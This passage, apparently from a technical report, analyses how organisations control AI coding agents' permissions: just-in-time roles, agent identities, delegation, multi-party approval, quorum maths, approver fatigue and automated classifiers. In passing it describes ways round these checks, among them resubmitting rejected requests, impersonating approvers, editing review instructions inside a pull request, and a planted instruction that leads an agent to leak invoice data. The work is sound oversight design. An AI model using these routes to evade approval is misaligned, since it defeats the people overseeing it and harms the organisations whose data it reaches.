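A role gives the same access whether or not its holder needs it that day. *Just-in-time access* lasts only for a task and then ends automatically. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, for example, manages temporary access to administrative roles in the company's Azure cloud and in Entra, its system for managing accounts and permissions.

If an engineer needs an administrative role only a few times a month, an administrator can make the engineer *eligible* for it, permanently or between two dates. The engineer gets the role's access only after activating it.

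To activate an eligible role, the engineer picks it from a list and, if the organization requires it, confirms their identity with a second factor such as a code. The engineer enters a reason, can limit the request to particular resources, and chooses how long the access lasts. According to Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management*, administrators can set the maximum from one to 24 hours.

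Some roles also require approval, while for others the engineer's own request is enough. Microsoft says approvers have 24 hours to respond, after which the engineer has to submit a new request. Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* recommends choosing at least two approvers for each role because of workload. Requiring two of them to agree would be a separate control, known as multi-party authorization.

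Once the request goes through, the system adds the role within seconds, and it removes the role just as quickly when the time runs out. Microsoft warns that an application that has stored the engineer's old status may keep allowing access for a while. The engineer can give up the role early, but not in the first five minutes.

Expiry can also fail because Entra doesn't allow a group to lose its last active owner. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* describes a case where a user temporarily becomes a group's owner and the permanent owner then leaves. The system tries for up to 30 days to end the temporary ownership, then stops, and the user remains an owner.

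Just-in-time access shortens the time in which a stolen account or a mistake can do damage. But the bigger decision comes earlier, when an administrator makes someone eligible and decides whether activation needs approval. Microsoft lets holders of the Privileged Role Administrator role control these settings. An administrator can also extend an expiring assignment without anyone's approval, although the system notifies the other administrators.

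The process suits people better than agents. A second factor shows that a person is present, and having to type a reason may make that person reconsider, whereas an agent can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. The time limits are also based on human speed, and an agent can make many more changes in an hour than someone fixing a fault by hand. If an engineer activates a role for an hour and then starts a coding agent under the same account, the agent may be able to use the role for the rest of that hour.

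### Giving agents their own accounts

Microsoft now offers separate accounts for agents, called agent identities, with their own process for requesting access. An agent or its *sponsor*, a person responsible for its access, can request a bundle of permissions called an access package, and the request goes to the package's approvers. An administrator can also assign a package directly. Before a package expires, the system notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the organization's policy allows it. Microsoft says the agent loses that access if the sponsor does nothing. When a sponsor leaves the company, their manager takes over the role so that the agent always has someone responsible for it.

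Microsoft blocks agents from receiving some permissions, no matter who tries to grant them. Nobody can make an agent a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator, and even an administrator can't consent to giving it full control of all user accounts. Microsoft explains that many powerful permissions were designed on the assumption that "a human administrator with careful intent" would use them. That assumption also failed when AWS engineers let Kiro work with the engineers' permissions. Microsoft's limit is mandatory, because it restricts the people who grant access as well as the agents that receive it.

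Microsoft says that agents can have only lower-privilege roles, but its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator, which covers a whole organization's email. The list also includes Customer LockBox Access Approver, whose holder can approve requests by Microsoft's support engineers to see the customer's data. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) tested Azure's separate system of resource roles and found no restrictions on which roles agents could receive. An agent could even receive the Owner role, which lets it assign roles to others as well as use its own access.

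The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026) reported that holders of Agent ID Administrator, a role for managing agents, could take control of application accounts unrelated to agents. This leak is much like the one in Dana's matrix.

Microsoft also lets administrators grant permissions to a *blueprint*, a template from which an organization creates agents. Every agent made from the blueprint inherits those permissions. This avoids many repeated requests, but an approver may be deciding for agents that don't exist yet and whose tasks nobody has described.

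Even when agents have their own accounts, they fit poorly into fixed roles. An employee's role is based on a job that changes slowly, but within one task an agent may read a design document, run tests and hand its changes to another agent. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that nobody can list in advance every action such an agent might need. A role broad enough for the whole task gives the agent more access than it needs at each step.

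### When agents grant access to other agents

An agent that delegates part of its work usually has to delegate some access too. The safest general rule is *attenuation*, under which each delegate gets no more access than its delegator has. If a user gives the first agent permissions G₀, and the next two agents in the chain receive G₁ and G₂, then G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂, where ⊇ means "includes everything in". ARBAC97, by contrast, lets a security officer assign roles that the officer has never had. A company could reasonably let its agents delegate under attenuation while giving them no administrative roles.

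*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a stricter version, in which an agent passes on only the permissions that the subtask requires, down to particular operations such as reading certain rows of a database. It also suggests *meta-permissions*, which determine what permissions an agent may grant to others. If M₀ is the set that the first agent may pass on, then G₀ ⊇ M₀ ⊇ G₁. For example, the team's coding agent might have `read` and `write` but be able to pass on only `read`. It could then start a second agent to look for bugs, but not one to fix them.

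Meta-permissions serve much the same purpose as the asterisk in the Graham-Denning scheme, but Tomašev and colleagues propose them for a reason specific to delegation, which is that an agent may be good at a task and still be a poor judge of whether another agent is competent or trustworthy. They suggest that when such an agent wants to delegate, an outside verifier should check the proposal and approve the transfer. The company must then decide who or what the verifier is, so it still has to choose an approver.

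Withdrawing access should also work differently between agents. Under ARBAC97, the roles a security officer assigns stay in force after the officer changes jobs, because the officer assigned them on the organization's behalf. An agent delegates access only to finish its own task, so Tomašev and colleagues want an automatic cutoff that cancels access along the whole chain if one agent starts behaving suspiciously. Their paper describes a framework but doesn't test it.

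Common access tokens make this difficult. Under OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app" screens, a token's contents are fixed when it is issued. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a coding agent that passes a job to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf would need several nested tokens. They propose storing each delegation as a relationship, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and checking the relationships whenever an agent acts. Their design adds to an organization's existing access rules, so it can narrow what an agent may do without changing those rules. They formally proved some of the design's properties and measured its speed on large synthetic models, but these results don't show how well it would work in a real company.

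Even when software enforces attenuation perfectly, delegates can still exceed the original grant together, as in Zhou and Zhang's purchasing example, or misuse access they properly received.

Enforcement becomes harder when a delegate belongs to another organization. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), points out that a company can control the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. If the team's coding agent sends work to a supplier's agent, the company can limit the access it grants. Whether the supplier's agent shares the code with a third agent depends on the supplier's controls and on what the two companies have agreed.

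## How does multi-party authorization work, and how many approvers are enough?

*Multi-party authorization* blocks an operation until a set number of distinct approvers agree. Engineers usually write the rule as k-of-n, meaning at least k of n named approvers must say yes. The number k must be at least two, because under a 1-of-2 rule one person still decides alone.

### One request through AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a version called Multi-party approval. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes three roles, which are requester, administrator and approver. The administrator invites a team of approvers and sets how many must agree. According to AWS, a team has three to 20 approvers, and at least two must agree. Everyone invited has to accept the invitation within 24 hours, and if anyone declines, the team stays inactive.

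AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* gives the example of a company that suspects an attacker has got into its main account. The company's backups sit in a "logically air-gapped vault", a backup store with extra security. An engineer working from a separate recovery account needs to reach them. If the vault's team has a 2-of-3 rule, the request goes like this:

1. The engineer asks AWS to connect the recovery account to the vault. The engineer's account must already have permission to start an approval session, as AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains.
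2. AWS holds the operation as pending, opens a 24-hour session and emails the three approvers.
3. An approver follows the link to a separate portal, reads the details of the request and the engineer's comments, and votes.
4. AWS emails that approver a six-digit code. The approver has 10 minutes and three attempts to enter it, and the vote then counts.
5. When a second approver agrees, AWS runs the operation automatically and the connection appears in the recovery account.

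On AWS, a request fails if the second approval doesn't arrive within 24 hours, so nobody can get a request through by sending it while the approvers are on vacation.

AWS runs the approved operation with the requester's own permissions, so the vote can't make up for a permission the engineer lacks. The vote can still expand access, because this operation opens the backups to the recovery account. Revoking that access is also a protected operation, so it requires another vote.

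The control covers only seven operations, four for backups and three for the cryptographic keys used in payments. Assigning an ordinary role isn't one of them, so the software team couldn't use the control to require approval before giving its coding agent permission to deploy. AWS advises against using the control for operations that have to run immediately or whose risk doesn't justify the overhead.

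### Who can change the approvers?

To keep an administrator from replacing the approvers with friends, AWS requires the team's approval for changes to the team itself. According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, the administrator proposes a draft, the existing approvers vote on it in an ordinary 24-hour session, and the old rules stay in force until the change takes effect. Deleting the team also requires a vote. So does detaching a vault from the team, because an administrator could otherwise easily avoid the approval requirement that way.

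A quorum of approvers can weaken this protection, because AWS requires the same number of approvals to change the team as for any other request. In a 3-of-5 team, three approvers can vote to lower the threshold to two, and after that any two members can approve a request.

The administrator of the company's user accounts could impersonate approvers, who sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's system for managing employees' accounts. The administrator could reset two approvers' credentials, sign in as each of them and cast both votes. The log would show two approvers, although only one person had acted. AWS (2026) introduced the emailed code on February 2, 2026, to prevent this.

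The code makes the control depend on the security of the approvers' mailboxes. If the same administrator also runs the company's email, or an AI assistant can read an approver's inbox, the code is weaker evidence that the approver cast the vote.

### Broad and narrow approvals at Google

Google uses multi-party authorization more widely inside its own systems. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) describes a shared software library that checks whether a user may perform an action. One change to the library can make multi-party authorization available to every service that uses it, and a configuration change can then require it for particular actions. AWS customers can require it only for actions that AWS supports.

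Companies often use multi-party authorization for broad access, such as membership of a group that can work on live systems. Barrett and colleagues recommend narrower approvals where possible, because an approver who sees one specific operation can be much more confident about what it will do. For example, a coding agent might get standing permission to deploy to production, which requires its approvers to judge releases that nobody has written yet. Permission to deploy one particular version tonight is easier to judge, but the team will need a new approval for the next release.

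A second approver can catch a mistake, and an attacker then has to compromise another person or prepare a change that looks harmless to a reviewer. Barrett and colleagues consider multi-party authorization of little value unless approvers can realistically refuse. They give the example of an engineer who feels uncomfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from somebody standing over the engineer's desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

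### Who should not count toward the quorum?

If the requester's vote counts, a two-approval rule requires only one other person to agree. AWS's definitions of requester and approver don't rule out one person being both, so when a company chooses its approval team, it should decide whether members can vote on their own requests.

It's less obvious who the requester is when a coding agent writes the change. A developer who gives GitHub's Copilot a task doesn't write the code, but they choose the task and may steer the work, which makes them a less independent reviewer. The developer can approve the pull request (the proposal to add the change to the main code), but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that this approval won't count toward the number the repository requires, so someone else must approve it too. During a preview in 2025, GitHub didn't let the developer approve it at all.

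The same exclusion can protect permission grants. For example, a pull request that edits a team's shared Claude Code rules can widen the agent's permissions. Without the exclusion, one developer could ask an agent to write the change and then give the required approval.

GitHub can apply this exclusion only if it knows who made the request. In a Microsoft Teams channel, several people may discuss a change before Copilot writes it, and the pull request then carries Copilot's identity. According to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams* (2026), repositories that use GitHub's rulesets and already require at least one approval need one more for these pull requests by default. A repository that normally requires two approvals will need three.

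An extra approval makes up for one unidentified requester, but it doesn't ensure that anyone outside the conversation looks at the change. If three people with write access planned the change together and all three may approve it, they can supply the whole quorum themselves.

Since September 1, 2026, an approval from Copilot's own code reviewer can also count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says the feature is off by default and that administrators can limit it to certain files. The announcement makes no exception for code that Copilot wrote. If a repository requires one approval and Copilot supplies it, the developer who requested the change may be the only person who has seen it. Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, according to GitHub, so whoever writes a change can edit those instructions in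 the same pull request.

### A proposal for agents

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a technical format for proving that a quorum approved an agent's action. It's an Internet-Draft, a working document that one company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no standards status, and its September 2026 revision expires on March 10, 2027.

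Under the proposal, each approver uses a personal device to sign a digital fingerprint of the exact action. Before the action runs, software checks that:

- every signature is valid and refers to the same action;
- every signer is on the list of eligible approvers for that action;
- the signers are all different people, and none of them started the request;
- each signer used a different device key;
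- enough people signed within the time limit, which is 15 minutes by default.

If any check fails, the quorum fails. The separate check on device keys catches one device enrolled under two names. A person who enrolled two devices under two names would still pass, so the company has to verify each person's identity at enrollment.

A policy can also require approvals in a fixed order, for instance with an inspector general last. Each approver after the first signs a fingerprint of the previous approver's completed approval, including the signature, so nobody can sign until the previous approver has finished. Schrock added this because earlier revisions of the format linked each approval only to the text of the one before, which let somebody prepare all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. The company's own team wrote all three programs that check the format, and Schrock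 says the programs' matching results aren't independent evidence that it works.

The draft acknowledges that signatures don't prove anyone read or understood the request, and that enough approvers acting together can still approve something harmful. Schrock suggests recording how long each approver took, so that an approval given seconds after the request appeared would be evidence of rubber-stamping.

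### The chance that a bad request passes

Suppose that each approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability p, that all n approvers vote, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that the request passes a k-of-n rule is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With p = 0.1, a 2-of-2 rule lets through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of bad requests. Under a 2-of-3 rule, there are three ways for exactly two approvers to make the mistake, which gives 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%. All three make it another 0.1% of the time, so the total is 2.8%.

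The table also uses p = 0.864 to show what happens if approvers miss most of what they should catch. That rate comes from an experiment in which people answered prompts about single actions, not requests for wider permissions.

| Rule | Bad requests that pass, p = 0.1 | Bad requests that pass, p = 0.864 |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 86% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 75% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 95% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 64% |
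| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 98% |

When approvers are careless, a 2-of-3 rule lets through more bad requests than a single approver would, even though it looks stricter. The third approver gives a bad request another chance to get its second approval. The rule is a majority vote, so it reinforces whatever most of the approvers tend to do. If each approver passes a bad request with probability p, the 2-of-3 rule passes 3p² − 2p³ of bad requests, which is more than p whenever p is between one half and one.

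A large team with a low threshold can approve bad requests even when each approver is careful. AWS allows a team of 20 to require only two approvals. If all 20 consider a bad request and each independently has a 10% chance of approving it, the request passes 61% of the time. An organization that enlarges a team to cover more time zones should therefore consider raising the threshold.

The formula also covers only a single attempt, and an agent can easily rewrite a rejected request and submit it again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of approval under a 2-of-2 rule, a bad request would have about a 50% chance of being approved at least once in 70 attempts. Approvers would probably notice the repetition long before then, but only if the system shows them the earlier refusals.

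### What a veto changes

Under a plain k-of-n rule, approvers can outvote a colleague who has spotted something wrong. In AWS, for example, a request to a 2-of-3 team can still pass with one rejection if the other two people approve it.

Under a single-rejection veto, any one of the three approvers could stop a request. If all three vote, a bad request passes only if it fools all of them, which has probability p³. That is 0.1% with careful approvers and 64% with careless ones, the same as under a 3-of-3 rule. If one approver is away and the rule ignores missing votes, the chances are 1% and 75%, the same as under a 2-of-2 rule, so adding the third approver no longer makes a bad request more likely to pass.

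Approvers need time to use a veto. AWS runs the operation as soon as the threshold is met, so an approver who opens the email an hour later is too late to stop it. The system would have to wait for everyone's vote or add a delay before acting. The lack of such a delay also mattered in the theft from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange.

Vetoes also block more good requests. If each approver wrongly rejects 5% of them, a 2-of-3 rule without a veto blocks about 0.7%, while a veto with all three voting blocks 14%. With a veto, one stubborn approver or one stolen account could hold up every change. As a compromise, EP-QUORUM makes each refusal a signed record that nobody can later turn into an approval, but lets whoever relies on the quorum decide how much weight to give it.

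A veto is better suited to decisions that expand an agent's permissions than to decisions that reduce them. If a veto wrongly blocks a team's coding agent from getting internet access, the agent keeps working with the access it has. But if a veto blocks the removal of internet access, the agent keeps a permission that most approvers no longer want it to have.

### When approvers make the same mistake

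Two approvers often rely on the same information. If the request describes `devbox run *` as permission to run tests, both may approve it based on that description. They may also read the same AI-written summary, or one may approve because the other already has.

A simple model treats a fraction c of mistakes as common to both approvers. With probability c, the two effectively make one judgment between them, which is wrong with probability p. Otherwise they judge separately, and both are wrong with probability p². A bad request then passes a 2-of-2 rule with probability

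cp + (1 − c)p².

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.3, this gives 0.03 + 0.007, or 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent approvers. The value of c is only an illustration and would differ between teams and kinds of request.

Requiring a third approver does little to prevent shared mistakes. If all three approvers are prone to the common errors, a 3-of-3 rule still passes cp + (1 − c)p³, or about 3.1%. More approvers of the same kind can't bring this below 3%. Some of the shared errors may disappear if the third person checks different evidence, by reading the permission rule or testing it in a sandbox.

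Barrett and colleagues at Google describe a technical version of this problem. In a large organization, all the approvers may use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can take over one can probably take over several. They propose what they call three-factor authorization, in which the person making the request confirms it on a separate, more secure phone. A dishonest employee can still confirm their own request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend also requiring a second person's approval.

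The way a system presents a request can also make approvers more likely to make the same mistake. Schrock worries that a dishonest system could show each approver a different description, and recommends that later approvers in important cases see the earlier decisions. This makes inconsistencies easier to notice, but an approver who sees two signatures may assume that the request has already been checked. Hiding colleagues' votes until an approver has reached a view would reduce this risk, although it would rule out the chain of informed approvals that Schrock wants.

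### Approvers who are away

Stricter rules also make it harder to get a decision. If each approver is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, the team can reach a quorum this often:

| Rule | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|
| One approver | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% |

A 2-of-2 rule would fail almost one time in five. Adding a third eligible approver reduces that to about one in 36 but, with p = 0.1, raises the share of bad requests that pass from 1% to 2.8%. This probably explains why AWS requires at least three approvers and recommends a threshold below the size of the team. A 3-of-5 rule requires five people's attention, and it does better than 2-of-2 on both measures if they are careful but is the worst rule in the error table if they are careless.

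Availability depends heavily on the deadline. An approver in a two-hour meeting still has time to answer an AWS request, which stays open for 24 hours, but may miss EP-QUORUM's 15-minute window between the first signature and the last. The short window gives an attacker less time to compromise a remaining approver once others have signed. For most grants to agents, waiting until tomorrow does little harm, so a longer deadline seems reasonable.

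Excluding the requester also leaves fewer eligible approvers. If one of three approvers requests broader permissions under a 2-of-3 rule, both of the others must approve, and the chance of reaching a quorum falls to 81%. A team whose approvers also make requests should name four approvers, so that three remain eligible.

The calculation assumes that the list of approvers is current, but people change jobs and stop reading notifications. AWS counts an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response. If too few active approvers remain to meet the threshold, the team can't approve requests or vote to replace the inactive ones, and the company has to go through a recovery process. AWS introduced test requests to find such problems early (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026) and recommends running one every 90 days.

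For a risky grant, a sensible starting point for the software team is to require two approvals from three eligible people. The requester shouldn't be one of the three, and any rejection should stop the grant. Requiring a third approval is worth the delay mainly when that approver knows something the others don't, such as what the agent could reach from the production network. If the approvers are likely to accept whatever they're sent, most bad requests will pass even under a 3-of-3 rule, and the team would gain more by sending them fewer requests with better evidence.

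## Do human approvers notice dangerous requests?

The 86.4% error rate used in the last section comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default in Claude Code. The company wanted to know whether its classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

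The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

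If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue* as people no longer paying close attention to what they're approving. Some of the decline may have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, and people who click quickly may be more likely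 to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so sending people fewer prompts would help, but probably not enough.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These problems probably don't account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate for engineers guarding their own live systems, and an even poorer one for people who have a day to consider a permission grant.

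### Prompts and plans

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only one request in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. The more telling figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. A user may dislike the proposed design. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't started work, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a task they want finished. The 39% figure is therefore evidence that people read plans and push back on them, but not that they would spot a dangerous one.

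Even so, the difference suggests that teams should present requests for wider permissions as plans rather than prompts. Suppose the software team's coding agent needs open internet access. If the request appears mid-task with the options "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again", the developer will probably approve it. The team could instead send the approver a short proposal before work starts, listing the sites the agent needs, the private code it can already read, and a narrower option, such as access to one package registry. The approver can then change the request, which is easier than refusing a colleague outright.

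*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall in both groups). Prompts usually show a command, such as `npm test`, rather than what it will do to the files.

### Attention in ordinary work

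Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

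This is weaker evidence than the experiment, although it does cover people's own work. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented nothing.

Code review is closer to deciding whether to grant an agent permissions, because reviewers can read the whole change and take hours over it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public repositories. The study divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from earliest to latest. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of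 code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably growing used to the agents and inspecting their work less. They point out that the typical pull request didn't get smaller, and that approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But both findings are also consistent with the agents writing better code, which would attract fewer comments too. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Even in the last stage, more than half of the reviews ended with comments or a request for changes, so people clearly approve whole changes less readily than they approve prompts.

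Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its permission requests carelessly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, against 43% of the others), even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long they had used agents. These are developers' own reports, but they suggest that a company shouldn't assume a careful code reviewer will also read permission requests closely.

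### Does a second person help?

The *four-eyes principle* requires at least two people to take part in a decision. Organizations often recommend it to fight corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants who played a bribery game for real money.

In each of ten rounds, a player acting as a client could send a bribe to an official, who received three times the amount if they accepted it. The official then chose whether to deliver a favor. Delivering it cost the official 4 units and earned the client 16, but it took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The instructions used neutral language and didn't mention corruption.

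In some sessions, two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The corrupt deal failed if they disagreed after that, so each official had a veto. If the officials had decided independently, two of them should have completed no more corrupt deals than one would for the same bribe.

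Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received as much as a single official would have, and 42% when they had to split the bribe. Schikora attributes the difference to pairs being better at working out that cooperating with the client would be profitable over ten rounds. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for others. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and also found more corruption when groups decided, among both those paying bribes and those receiving them.

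People who approve an agent's permissions rarely take bribes, but they may share an interest in saying yes. If a release is late, two members of the software team both benefit from letting the agent deploy, while the risk falls largely on customers. A veto helps only if someone is willing to use it after hearing a colleague's arguments. The team could include an approver who gains nothing from the release and collect votes before the approvers discuss the request. Schikora's game might have produced a different result with different payoffs, and its participants dealt with the same people for all ten rounds.

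### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient, mainly to catch honest mistakes. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to show that a second check reduces errors or harm.

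The good study that found no significant link doesn't prove that double-checking fails. In that simulation, 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient. 33% of the pairs who had to double-check caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who didn't, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, so the nurses may have been more careful with one of them.

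A larger study suggests that many second checks aren't independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did some form of complete check for 93.5% of them, but they checked only 36 (1%) independently. In nearly all the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

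Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors where the rules required nurses to double-check. Their estimate was imprecise, partly because nurses completed nearly all the required checks. When double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses did it. They may have asked for help when something looked wrong, or those who asked may have been more careful anyway. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

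Two people can miss a problem even when they look at the right detail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-checking stage. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways double-checking may fail. Checking can become automatic, each nurse may leave some of the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. People who approve an agent's permissions can also leave responsibility to one another.

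*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports an experiment on how sharing responsibility affects people who supervise automated equipment. Participants who shared the job with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, so two people together did no better than one. This reduced effort when sharing a task is called *social loafing*. It disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and two people then did better than one.

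### What improves review

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a better approval screen. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so an approver can see the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier steps.

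The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them dangerous:

| What the screen showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
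| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of the combined effect may also have helped, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 dangerous requests on each of those two screens. The volunteers also saw far more dangerous requests than an approver normally would, which may have kept them alert.

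This approach suits grants well because the danger often comes from combining permissions, as with the software team's three requests. When the team asks for permission to deploy, its approver could see one sentence describing what the agent could do with all three permissions together. Each part of that sentence should link to the rule or log entry behind it, as in Hossain and colleagues' design, so the approver can check it. But even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the dangerous requests.

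The hospital studies only indirectly support hiding the first approver's vote from the second, because independent checks were so rare. Voluntary checks did better in those studies, which suggests asking for a second opinion selectively. Replying to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices also argued that hospitals should keep independent checks but use them judiciously. For the software team, that could mean requiring two careful reviews before giving the agent permission to deploy, and none before letting it run a code formatter.

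Approvers also need enough time and a colleague who is free to help. Zhao and colleagues found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse made double checks less likely. Hospitals got more nurses to follow the rules by combining training with reminders, ongoing feedback or barcode systems that recorded the checks. But the evaluations were limited, and better compliance doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

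Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check the work of anyone with a long run of approvals, but they didn't test either idea. Cymek's result suggests that individual feedback could help. Approvers seldom get it, because a bad grant may cause no visible trouble for months. A company could provide it by occasionally sending approvers a request with a known flaw, as Anthropic's vendor did, and privately telling each of them whether they caught it. The test would need to be set up so that approving the request gave the agent no real access. AWS's test requests already show whether approvers respond, and adding a flaw would also show whether they had read the request.

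## Can an AI system act as an approver?

An AI system can approve or block single actions, and both Claude Code and Codex use one this way. Letting it approve wider permissions is riskier, because one wrong approval affects everything the agent does under the new grant.

An *automated approver* is a model or rule engine that allows or blocks a request in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does this job. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

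### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and it writes a command that deletes several branches from the shared server. Claude Code first checks the developer's permission rules. If no rule settles the matter, the command goes to a classifier, a step that most file reads and edits inside the project skip. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it flags the command, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic says the classifier would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the developer may have meant only their local copies.

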